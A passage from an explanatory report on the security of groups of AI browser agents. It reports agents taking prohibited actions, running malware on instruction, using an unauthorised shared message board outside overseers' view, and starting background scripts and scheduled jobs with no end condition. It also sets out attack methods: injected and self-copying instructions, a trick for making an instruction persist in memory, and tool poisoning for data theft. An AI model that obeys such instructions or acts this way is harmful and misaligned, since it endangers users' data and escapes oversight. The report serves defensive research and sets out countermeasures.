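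*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models available by July 2025 would run malware when instructed to by a document or by another agent. In one set-up, an agent with access to a computer's command line read a document containing the hidden instruction, and 15 of the 18 models ran the malware. In another, the agent that read the document had no command-line access and had to ask a second agent that had it. All 18 models ran the malware when another agent asked, including the three that had refused when they found the instruction in the document (Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models). Whenever the attack worked, the user still got a correct answer to the original question.

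Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the attack up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded, so the 100% doesn't mean that the attack worked every time. The second agent's only job was to run whatever it received, so it had little reason to refuse. A calendar agent has a narrower job, so it has more reason to treat a request as odd, although a request to share a calendar looks much less odd than a request to run an unknown program.

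An agent may also continue a harmful plan that it would seldom have started. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model set-ups in 20 scenarios where an agent could take a prohibited action. On normal tasks, agents took such an action in 0 to 5% of cases. When they inherited unsafe work in progress and had to continue it, the rate rose to between 40 and 95%, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone simply asked for the same harmful result. The inherited work included earlier reasoning and a pending action, so it probably influenced the agents more than a two-line message from a hotel agent would. The experiment also covered only one handoff and didn't show an unsafe plan spreading by itself through a group.

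### Four classes of unsafe data path

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which describes such attacks by dividing a browser agent's surroundings into four zones: the agent's own context and local state, the outside servers that run the model, the sites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. Data crosses between these zones along four kinds of path that lack adequate control.

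| Class | Where data moves | In the Lisbon trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INJECTION | From an untrusted source into the agent's context | The hotel agent reads the review |
| CTX_IN | From a site with private data into the context | The calendar agent reads the user's appointments |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the context into a site with private data | The calendar agent changes the calendar's sharing settings |
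| CTX_OUT | From the context to the outside | The hotel agent types something into a form that a stranger can read |

Agents need several of these paths for normal work. A calendar agent, for example, has to read appointments. The danger comes from combining them, which Trail of Bits demonstrated on several AI browsers. It didn't name the products because their vendors had declined to coordinate on disclosure.

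INJECTION alone made an agent state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. When the testers added REV_CTX_IN, a request to summarise a page caused the browser to sign in silently to an account they controlled, where the user might then have typed private information. INJECTION with CTX_OUT leaked the chat's contents. It also leaked Instagram contact names and message snippets after the agent read a malicious direct message there. Adding CTX_IN let the testers obtain data from a different site where the user was signed in, and infer the user's location from personalised search results.

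The attack in the Lisbon trip example combines INJECTION in the hotel tab with REV_CTX_IN in the calendar tab. Trail of Bits designed its scheme for one agent with one context, so it has no class for the message between the two agents. For the calendar agent, that message amounts to a second INJECTION from a source that looks trustworthy.

A slightly different instruction would involve all the classes that data theft needs, but split them between the agents. Suppose the hotel agent passes on a request to the calendar agent for the user's other appointments. The calendar agent reads them (CTX_IN) and replies, and the hotel agent types them into the booking form (CTX_OUT). A check on each agent separately would find no dangerous combination, because the hotel agent can't open the calendar, and the calendar agent has neither visited an untrusted page nor sent anything outside the group. The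 message channel connects the calendar to the review even though each tab has its own agent.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) points out that most earlier attacks on AI browsers targeted a single page. Those attacks therefore reveal little about paths between sites. Trail of Bits' remedy restricts an agent's requests according to the origins in its context. In a group of agents, those origins would have to include any whose content arrived in messages from other agents.

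### Instructions that copy themselves

An injected instruction to change the calendar only has to reach the calendar agent. An attacker who doesn't know which agent has the useful tools can add a request to pass the whole instruction on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes an early example, Morris II, which spread between email assistants. Each assistant that processed an infected email leaked data and forwarded the instruction to the next.

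Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, applied the idea to agents within one system. Their instruction has four parts. The first makes the agent drop its original task, the second assigns jobs to particular agents according to their tools, the third is a shared note that collects data as it passes between agents, and the fourth tells each agent to repeat everything to the next. Agents that normally do different tasks in turn, such as reading, summarising and editing, then all do the same thing.

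The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in chains that began with an agent reading an email, a PDF or a web page. In some chains every agent saw the full message history, while in others each saw only part of what earlier agents had written. Lee and Tiwari compared the self-copying instruction with a one-off instruction that only asked the first agent to give the second an order. With partial histories, the one-off version had trouble spreading past two agents, and only the self-copying version reached further. With full histories, copying mattered less because later agents could read the original instruction themselves. For data theft in longer chains, the one-off version did about 8% better, probably because agents made more mistakes when they had to copy a long instruction as well as do their part.

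GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring the attack, but when it did obey, it copied the instruction and carried out its part more accurately. The experiments on summaries in the previous section are consistent with this. A strong model that can relay "refundable fares only" through six handoffs can presumably relay an injected instruction too.

Lee and Tiwari also replaced the standing instructions of one GPT-4o agent and let it talk with others in random pairs, in groups of 10 to 50 agents. The injected instruction reached every agent in about 5 turns in the group of 10 and about 11 turns in the group of 50. Its spread depended on the agents' memory, which supplied three stored notes at a time, chosen partly by an importance score from 1 to 10 that a model assigned. The instruction included text that raised its own score from about 2 to 10. Without that text, it stopped spreading after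 three turns because agents no longer retrieved it. A short exchange between tab agents may need no stored memory, but a longer one gives an instruction more chances to drop out of the context.

Putting the sender's name in front of every message reduced successful attacks by only 5%. The label identified the sender as another agent but didn't show whether the text came from the user or from a stranger's review. Labels worked much better together with other defences. Combined with a rule never to change the user's instructions, they cut the success rate to 3%, though only against attacks that Lee and Tiwari had written by hand.

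Later studies looked at agents that don't message each other directly. In *CARI* (2026), a coding agent picked up an instruction and wrote it into a file it was creating. A new agent that used the file obeyed the instruction and copied it into another file, and the chain continued in this way. The agents shared no conversation, but the instruction survived the maximum of five hops with all three models tested. This shows that such chains are possible, but not how often they would succeed. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies spread through ordinary reading and writing that users have authorised. Tab agents that edit a shared itinerary read and write in this way, so blocking direct messages between them wouldn't be enough to prevent spread if they still worked in the same document.

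Agents have also found shared places to write when no attacker was helping them. Wu and colleagues recount reports that OpenAI agents working on separate tasks exchanged information through an unauthorised message board. An outside investigation counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also used a public wiki as a message board. It is unclear how so many agents came to use the same board. Common inputs or independent discovery could explain it as well as a hidden channel could.

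### When an instruction keeps spreading

Whether a self-copying instruction grows or dies out depends roughly on one product:

*R* = *kq*

If *k* peers read each message and each has a chance *q* of passing the instruction on, each affected agent adds an average of *R* = *kq* new ones. With four peers and a 30% chance, *R* is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the number of newly affected agents grows by 20% at each step. If the chance falls to 20%, *R* is 0.8 and the number shrinks by 20% at each step. The threshold between growth and decline is *R* = 1, where the number stays constant on average.

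The idea comes from epidemiology, through research on computer viruses. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Kephart and White modelled viruses on a network and found that an infection persisted only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure. Xie and colleagues' condition for errors to spread, *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*, has the same structure and includes recovery. *R* = *kq* leaves recovery out, which is reasonable for a ten-minute booking during which nobody is clearing infected agents.

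For a handful of tabs, the threshold is only a rough guide because the instruction quickly runs out of new agents to reach. In a group of five where each agent reads all the others, the first message already reaches all four peers. Chance also matters more in small groups. When *q* is 0.3, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none of the four peers passes the instruction on, even though *R* is above 1. Lowering *q* to 0.2 brings *R* below 1, but there is still a 59% chance that at least one peer passes it on.

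The attacker in the Lisbon trip doesn't need the instruction to keep spreading, because only the calendar agent can share the calendar. With three tabs, *k* is 2, so *R* exceeds 1 only if *q* is above one half. Suppose *q* is 0.2, and the calendar agent also has a 0.2 chance of acting on the instruction each time it reads it. The attack then succeeds directly through the hotel agent's message 20% of the time, and a second attempt through the flight agent adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 3%. The calendar therefore leaks in about 23% of cases, even though *R* is only 0.4.

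Real values of *q* also vary between agents and over time. Agents running on the same model tend to accept or reject the same instructions. Repeated messages give an instruction several chances to be accepted, and in *AgentWorm* (2026), retries raised the success rate with all five models tested. *AgentWorm* multiplies measured success rates by an assumed five contacts per agent and gets values of *R* from 2.0 to 4.2. Instructions that agents retold in their own words also weakened along the way and didn't travel as far as those passed on unchanged as files or links. Messages between tab agents are mostly retold text.

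In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) express the same threshold in terms of contacts. If an idea has a success rate of *p* per contact, it tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. They planted ideas and instructions designed to spread, and refined them over many rounds by keeping the versions that spread best. In one setting, six coding agents worked on a shared project. Several planted ideas spread well when the first agent could message everyone, but few spread when it could reach only one other agent, which had to persuade the rest. A hotel agent that could reach the calendar agent only through the flight agent would face the same bottleneck.

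In a longer chain of agents whose contexts were wiped between meetings, some of the ideas researchers had planted kept spreading, but their content changed along the way. Agents were less likely to pass an instruction on if they had a task to do, mainly because the task distracted them. They also passed it on less when their instructions described the channel as a social network instead of a direct connection. A short warning about self-spreading ideas gave nearly complete protection. Tab agents always have a task, and a warning is easy to add, so these results are fairly reassuring about self-copying instructions. They apply less to a single request to share a calendar, which doesn't have to copy itself and may not resemble anything in the warning.

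A group of agents can also stop an injection that would succeed against a single agent. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested two standard attacks that had worked in 37 to 77% of attempts against single agents. Neither worked against any of three multi-agent frameworks, because the instruction affected the agent that read it but didn't reach the agent with the dangerous tool. The comparison seems to favour the groups, since an attack on a single agent succeeded if the agent clicked on something or gave a wrong answer, while an attack on a group had to make it do something harmful, such as delete a file. An attack designed around the route between the agents then succeeded in 40 to 78% of attempts. The route in the Lisbon trip is short and easy to guess, because almost any booking ends up in a calendar.

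### What researchers measured in 2026

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between injections from outside a group of agents and injections from a peer. Paul and Nandy tested six agents that analysed financial documents: an orchestrator and specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They used 14 kinds of attack with 50 variants each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time when the instructions were in documents and tool results, 31% when they were in messages between agents, 28% when they manipulated the orchestrator's coordination, and 19% when a user typed them in.

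Messages from peers were therefore less dangerous here than outside content, which doesn't fit well with Lupinacci and colleagues' result. But Paul and Nandy measured how often an attack works, while Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether it ever works. Multiplying Paul and Nandy's two rates gives a chance of about 13% that a review takes over the hotel agent and then the calendar agent, assuming success at one step doesn't affect the other. Both rates are on the high side, because Paul and Nandy reworked variants that failed at first and reported the worst result among three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B).

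With four defences together, the overall success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, or to about 3.2% when averaged across the rates given for the four categories. Signing every message and recording its origin cut attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. The size of that drop is surprising, because a signature can reveal a forged message but not a genuine one from an agent that has followed instructions injected in a hotel review. Recording the origin may have contributed more to the drop than signing.

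In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after an agent has been compromised. They had seven finance agents running on GPT-4o mini process each request twice from the same starting data, once normally and once with a deliberate change, such as a lowered risk rating or a swapped account number. They scored how much each agent's output differed between the two runs. *Harm amplification* is the total difference across all the agents divided by the difference in the targeted agents alone.

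| What the researchers disturbed | Attack success | Difference in targeted agents | Difference in all agents | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 58.0% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.9 |
| Several agents acting together | 68.7% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| Context that several agents share | 70.7% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.6 |
| Any of these, with a delay or through memory | 60.4% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.5 |

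A single compromised agent had the highest amplification but caused the smallest total difference. The amplification ratio is high because the starting disturbance was small, and it falls when more agents count as targets. Some of the difference may also be ordinary variation, because a language model seldom repeats an answer word for word. A comparison between scenarios is more informative. Lowering one agent's risk rating led to a successful attack in 88% of cases, compared with 44% for a false stock price, because later agents used the rating to decide whether to approve a transfer. In the Lisbon trip, the equivalent would be a false "the user has approved this" from the hotel agent. The high success rate for shared context also suggests that a planted line in a shared itinerary is worse than one in a single message. Rahman and colleagues inserted the disturbances themselves, so the results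 don't measure how often an agent would ignore a malicious page.

An injection can enter through a page's tools as well as its text. If a page uses WebMCP, any script on it, even an advertisement's, may be able to register tools. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hostile script that did this on single agents with four tasks, including an online checkout. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and sent it data from the task.

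| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a genuine tool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Take a genuine tool's name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a tool with a misleading description | 72% | 78% | 75% | 38% | 62% |
| Hide the misleading part in a long description | 72% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 72% |

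Newer models did little or no better against replaced tools, since the agent sees a tool with the expected name and cannot tell that another script supplied it. The average success rate of attacks using misleading descriptions fell from 74% for the two older models to 59% for the three newer ones, but nearly all of that improvement came from Claude, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. These attacks were also harder to notice, because agents still finished the user's task about 81% of the time, compared with 18% or less after a tool had been replaced. A hotel agent misled in this way would send its peers a normal-looking confirmation.

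Lee and colleagues then tied each tool's name to the origin that had registered it and limited the data that tools from other origins could receive. None of the attacks leaked data, even though the agents still called the hostile tool in most attempts. An advertisement's script normally shares the page's origin, so a real browser would have to record which script registered each tool.

Newer models are better at resisting instructions in page text, at least those from Anthropic, which publishes detailed figures. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported that in a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly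 succeed, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently and been weak against others.

The Decoder reported that no attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes resistance to prompt injection as the model's largest gain in agent safety. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the self-copying instructions and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If tab agents come from different vendors, one could therefore be much easier to take over than the rest.

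The browser tests measure whether an agent obeys instructions on a page. A hotel agent that ignores an instruction in a malicious review would pass such a test, even if it included the instruction in an accurate summary and so passed it to the calendar agent. If the hotel agent obeys only 2% of malicious reviews, that result shows only that attacks depending on its obedience will be rare, however much the calendar agent trusts its output.

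## Exchanges that do not stop

Errors, drift and injected instructions usually still leave the user with a finished task, even if the agents chose the wrong room. Tab agents can also keep exchanging messages without finishing the task, because each message gives some agent a reason to send another. The user may see only three busy tabs and not notice the problem until the bill arrives.

### Four kinds of loop

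In a *delegation cycle*, agents hand off a task until it returns to one that has already had it. Suppose the hotel agent has to check whether the guest will arrive before reception closes, and passes the question to the flight agent. The flight agent has the landing time but not the travel time into town, so it passes the question to the calendar agent, which sometimes stores travel times. The calendar agent has no address for the hotel, so it passes the question back to the hotel agent.

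In a *livelock*, the agents keep acting but make no net progress. For example, the hotel agent finds that a stay from Wednesday would be cheaper and asks for a later arrival. The flight agent switches to a Wednesday flight, the calendar agent objects that the conference will have started by then, and the flight agent switches back to Tuesday. The hotel agent then asks for a later arrival again, and the cycle repeats.

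Two agents can also keep exchanging pleasantries after their work is done, because each replies to every message it receives. For example, after the hotel agent books the room, the flight agent thanks it. The hotel agent says it was glad to help and asks whether there is anything else. The flight agent says no and thanks it again. The overnight exchanges between the two shop agents in Anthropic's Project Vend look like a case of this.

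In a *message storm*, each round of messages triggers a larger one. For example, the calendar agent tells both peers that the trip is complete. Each peer acknowledges this to the whole group, and each acknowledgement triggers two more.

### How fast messages multiply

If each message triggers *k* replies, generation *n* holds *k*ⁿ messages, counting the opening message as generation 0. In a group of four agents that all answer every message to the whole group, *k* is 3, so one announcement leads to 3 replies, then 9, then 27, then 81. A *hop limit* of *h* stops the exchange after generation *h* and caps the total at:

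1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ʰ = (*k*ʰ⁺¹ − 1)/(*k* − 1)

With *k* = 3 and *h* = 4, this is (243 − 1)/2, or 121 messages. The same limit allows 31 messages for the three tabs of the Lisbon trip, where *k* is 2, and 7,381 for a group of ten.

When *k* is exactly 1, as with the two courteous agents, the formula would divide by zero, but the total is *h* + 1. Such an exchange doesn't grow, but it continues until something stops it. If *k* averages less than 1, the exchange dies out by itself after an average of 1/(1 − *k*) messages, just as a self-copying instruction dies out when *R* is below 1. Agents that answer only half of the messages they receive would produce about two messages per announcement.

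The number of tokens processed grows faster than the number of messages, because an agent usually rereads the conversation before each reply. Two hundred messages of 50 tokens contain only 10,000 tokens, but the agents process nearly a million if they reread everything each time.

### Why a limit on each agent can miss a loop

Most software for building agents can limit how long an agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists several examples. LangChain limits the number of iterations and warns that switching the limit off may cause infinite loops. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns, and AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI have similar limits. The paper argues that a limit needs to cover the whole path through which a loop feeds back into itself.

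A loop through several tabs can easily continue without reaching a per-task step limit. Suppose each agent may take 20 steps per task. In the delegation cycle, the flight agent reads the question, checks the landing time and passes the question on, which takes three steps. When the question comes back, the flight agent's software treats it as a new task and restarts the count at zero. If the other agents also take three steps each time, the group has taken 300 steps after 100 handoffs, but no agent has used more than 3 of its 20 on any task. A limit low enough to stop the loop would also stop the flight agent from searching for a flight. The software therefore needs to keep a single count for the user's request and pass it from tab to tab with the request.

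### Loops without an attacker

Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected records of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), mostly on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. A language model labelled the failures using MAST, a scheme of 14 failure types that the researchers developed by reading about 150 of the records. Needless repetition of completed steps was the most common type, at 15.7%, and failure to recognise when to stop accounted for 12.4%. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found rather than shares of runs.

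Stopping too early made up another 6.2%, half as much as failing to recognise when to stop, so a strict stopping rule may replace one failure with another. Among the frameworks, OpenManus tended to repeat steps, while the agents built on AppWorld, which worked under a supervisor without a fixed workflow, often stopped too early. The models were mainly GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older open ones, so current rates could be quite different.

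It is also unclear how well the figure for repetition applies to tabs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition in MAST assumes a shared process and doesn't arise when each agent has its own context, as tab agents do. But two agents with separate contexts can still ask each other the same question again, and may even be more likely to, since neither can see what the other has tried. The same paper lists a way of stopping too early that fits tabs well, in which an agent submits its work while a request to another agent is still unanswered.

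An early result resembles livelock more closely. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024) tested whether language models could move several agents across a grid to their destinations. In 77% of the failures, the agents began moving back and forth in one area of the map. The models almost never made an illegal move, so checking only whether each move was legal would not have revealed the problem.

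### The nine-day conversation

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One of the tests was an attempt to trap agents in a loop. It took four tries:

1. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked for about three more minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.
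2. The researcher asked Ash to record the time of each check in the file it was checking, so that every check changed the file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete.
3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began to post its source code for comparison. After about six minutes, Flux cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation.
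4. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Along the way the agents designed a coordination protocol, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

The last result is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone, because the instruction guaranteed that every message would get a reply. It does show that nothing in the set-up ended the exchange, and that someone who didn't own the agents could start it. Sixty thousand tokens over nine days is under 7,000 a day, and the most thorough setting of Xie and colleagues' checking layer used about as many for a single safe result. A loop that uses so few tokens could run for a long time before anyone noticed it on a bill.

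People can also mistake a prompted exchange for a loop. The idea for the test came from an incident in which two agents kept answering each other until their owner panicked and shut one down. A user had actually been prompting them every few messages.

### A loop caused by web pages

Web pages can also be designed to make browsing agents loop. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested this as one of three attacks in WebMASLab, a simulated web where they could give one agent or a group the same task, model, tools and browser. The attacker controls only web content, and all the agents are honest.

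The single agent has every tool. The group has a dispatcher that chooses which agent starts, a credential manager, and five specialists for shopping, social media, forms, research and files. The specialists can delegate to each other directly, much like agents in separate tabs, but they divide the work by subject and don't each have a tab. Malla and Siby tested four models under three conditions: ordinary instructions, "hardened" instructions with added safety rules, and a reasoning mode in which agents plan before they act. They ran each combination 12 times.

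In the Vault Mirage attack, an email leads to a fake Amazon login page at an unrelated address, and the attacker succeeds if the agents enter the user's saved Amazon password. In Header Heist, an online checkout fails, and a planted forum post recommends a "fix" that would send the attacker the data that keeps the user signed in. The table shows the share of runs in which the attacker obtained everything, across all three conditions.

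| Model | Vault Mirage, one agent | Vault Mirage, group | Header Heist, one agent | Header Heist, group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Splitting the work among agents reduced safety most where a single agent had been fairly safe, as with GPT-5.4 on the fake login page and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the forum post. Malla and Siby attribute this partly to each agent seeing only part of the job. For example, the agent that enters the password doesn't know that the link came from a stranger's email.

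GPT-5.2's better result as a group on Header Heist came mostly from agents' mistakes rather than caution. In 22 of 26 failed attacks on the GPT groups, an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked access to a tool it needed. The same mistake could have made a legitimate task fail.

Hardened instructions helped single agents more than groups against Header Heist. The instructions cut the attacker's success to zero for three of the four single agents, but for only one of the four groups. Many of the hardened single agents never opened the malicious post, while the groups still reached it about as often as before.

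The third attack, the Telephone Loop, works only on a group of agents. One malicious page gets the shopping agent to reveal its role and bring in a second agent, and another page gets the second agent to hand work back. In CrewAI, the framework Malla and Siby used, a delegation is a tool call that stays open until the other agent answers. If the shopping agent makes a new call while its first is still open, the model provider's software rejects the conversation and the run crashes. Malla and Siby counted an attack as successful if it caused this crash.

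| Model | Ordinary instructions | Hardened instructions | Reasoning mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With ordinary instructions, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on average against the three vulnerable models. Malla and Siby didn't run it on single agents, because a single agent has no one to delegate to. The contrast with the single-agent design therefore comes from how the attack works, not from a measured difference in caution.

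Hardening nearly eliminated the crashes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It prevented only two crashes in 12 runs for each GPT model, which could easily be chance. Reasoning mode didn't help. Malla and Siby noticed that in some group runs across the attacks, the planning step strengthened the agents' belief that the attacker's demand was a genuine requirement. The GPT groups never warned the user, who would have seen only a technical error.

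Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of a suspicious request in 92% of runs and never reached the second malicious page. But without hardened instructions, it had already told the first page its role in every run. Malla and Siby suspect that a less obvious second step would have worked. The rates are likely to become outdated quickly, because newer models have since replaced all four, and Claude Sonnet's rate with ordinary instructions fell from 100% to zero in one release.

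These loops ended in a crash, which lost the user's task but also stopped the spending. The crash was an unintended result of how CrewAI handles delegation. If each handoff opened a separate task, as in A2A, the same cycle might not crash and could continue until it reached some other limit.

A written rule may do little to prevent delegation cycles. In Malla and Siby's appendix, the file specialist's ordinary instructions tell it to include the chain of earlier delegators with each handoff and never to delegate to any of them. If the other specialists had the same instructions, which seems likely, the attack succeeded despite an explicit ban on such cycles.

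### The same rule in code

Programs can enforce such a ban without relying on a model's judgement. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested this by deliberately introducing faults into groups of agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that this method is used because many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

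MAS-FIRE tests 15 faults, three of which concern the flow of messages: messages sent back to their senders in a cycle, a storm of copies of one message, and messages sent to the wrong agents. It tested these faults on MetaGPT, a group of agents that write software in roles like those at a software company. MetaGPT still solved more than 93% of the programming tasks that it could solve without faults. Its code removes duplicates, detects cycles and gives each agent only messages from relevant roles, and it caught every fault of this kind.

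The result covers one system, because the other two that Jia and colleagues studied have no message system to disrupt. The faults were also easy for a program to recognise, since the researchers changed where messages went and how often, but not their content. A duplicate filter would not have stopped the nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux, because they kept moving on to something new.

### Hop limits

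A hop limit can stop an exchange without interpreting the text. Each message carries a counter, which the browser extension lowers whenever one agent's message prompts another. When the counter reaches zero, the extension stops delivering messages. The extension has to do the counting because a model may leave the counter out when it writes a new message.

A limit of four would interrupt the hotel booking in the earlier A2A example. The flight agent's request is generation 0. The message with the user's approval is generation 4, because the hotel agent first asks about the arrival time and then requests permission to pay. The hotel agent would book the room, but its message to the calendar agent would be generation 5 and exceed the limit, so the user would have a paid room that never appears in the calendar. Counting only new handoffs, not replies, would avoid this, but the two courteous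 agents could then keep replying to each other forever within one task.

Hop limits also do little against a storm in a large group, as the total of 7,381 messages for ten agents shows. They don't work on agents that communicate through a shared document either. An agent that reacts to a changed line in the itinerary isn't answering a message, so there is no counter to lower.

### Task identifiers

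If every handoff carries the identifier of the user's original request and a list of the agents that have handled it, a program can detect a delegation cycle as soon as the request returns to an agent on the list. Each handoff has to inherit the identifier automatically. In the Telephone Loop, the second page presented the returned work as a separate task, so a model that chose its own identifiers would probably have given that work a new one.

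Work often returns to an agent for good reasons. For example, the hotel agent may need to ask the flight agent, which has already had the task, about the arrival time. A rule against all returns would prevent such questions, as the file specialist's instructions in WebMASLab do. Cemri and colleagues attribute 6.8% of failures to agents that should have asked for clarification and didn't. It would be better to block a return only when it brings nothing new. The question about reception could then go back to the hotel agent only if it included a travel time.

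Identifiers do not stop two agents from repeatedly thanking each other, since those messages may not hand over any task. Agents also need a way to stay silent. OpenClaw, the software that ran Ash and Flux, has one for periodic check-ins, where an agent with nothing to report returns a fixed code that the software discards. The same option for messages between agents would bring *k* below 1 in most conversations, provided the models used it.

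### Checks that something has changed

A program can also compare the shared itinerary, bookings and budget before and after each round, and stop the agents when several rounds have changed nothing. Ash ended the first file-checking task in much the same way. As the second task shows, this comparison fails if the agents record the time of every check in the itinerary, because the itinerary then always changes. The program should therefore ignore such fields.

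Detecting livelock requires a record of more than the previous round. When the flight moves from Tuesday to Wednesday and back, each plan differs from the one before, but the third is the same as the first. A program can detect this if it compares each new plan with all earlier ones. If the price changes by a euro each time, the program must compare only the dates and the choice of flight and room, or it will miss the loop.

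Agents can also keep producing new output without making progress on the task. Ash and Flux produced an entire coordination protocol that their owner hadn't asked for. For the Lisbon trip, the program could check whether the group is closer to a booked flight, a booked room and two calendar entries.

That stricter check would cut off more legitimate work. A hotel agent may read twenty pages before it changes anything, and an agent waiting for the user's approval makes no visible progress. Repetition is also a poor warning sign. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

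### One budget for the group

A shared budget catches any kind of loop. The extension could allow 200 messages and 500,000 tokens for the whole trip, subtract what each agent uses, and stop all three agents when either runs out. Unlike a step limit in each tab, the budget doesn't reset at each handoff.

A token budget takes effect late, though, and limits only token use. At the rate of Ash and Flux's conversation, 500,000 tokens would last more than two months, so the budget needs a time limit as well. Background scripts like Ash's can run without using any tokens, so the software has to track and end them separately. A shared budget also lets one pair of agents use up tokens that the others need. If the flight and hotel agents use them all thanking each other, the calendar agent can't enter the trip.

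Like Harbor's limit on tool calls, a shared budget can cut off a slow search. It can also run out after the agents pay for the room but before they save the confirmation number. The extension should therefore refuse to start a payment when little of the budget is left, and reserve enough for a final message to the user listing what the agents have booked, what they have paid and what remains to be done.

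## Limits on the data and authority that pass between tabs

A shared budget limits how much the agents can do, but it doesn't stop the calendar agent from sharing the user's calendar with a stranger, which takes only a few clicks. Developers therefore also need to limit what each agent can read, send and change. The designs proposed so far assume that an agent will sometimes be deceived, and they limit the damage it can then do. The draft *Web Agent API* states, "We assume the model will be fooled." In guidance from June 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself and recommends fixed rules around it.

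Screening pages for malicious instructions is not yet reliable enough to replace such rules. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tested five detectors on pages with and without planted instructions. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but also flagged 6 to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. A hotel agent that refused a quarter of ordinary booking pages would be of little use. BrowseSafe missed 41 to 64% of the malicious pages.

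### How often browser agents leak data between sites

SOPBench is a benchmark that measures how often an agent carries private data from one site to another without the user's approval. In each test, the agent first does an ordinary task on a page with private information, such as a calendar or a bank account. The user then asks it to do something ordinary on a second site, such as reply to a post, where an attacker has planted an instruction to reveal the private data. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

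The benchmark pairs ten kinds of private site with five places where a leak could do harm (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms). Most of the pages are imitations generated by GPT-5.4, so no real user's data was at risk. The researchers ran each of the 50 pairs 100 times on three open-source agents. They had to operate the commercial browsers Comet and ChatGPT Atlas by hand, so those got three runs per pair. Averaging the published rates for attacks written by hand gives approximately these results:

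| Browser | Model | Runs with a leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowserOS | GPT-5.4-mini | 77% |
| BrowserOS | OpenAI o3 | 83% |
| BrowserOS | GPT-5.4 | 58% |
| Comet | GPT-5.4 | 64% |
| Comet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% |
| Comet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 66% |

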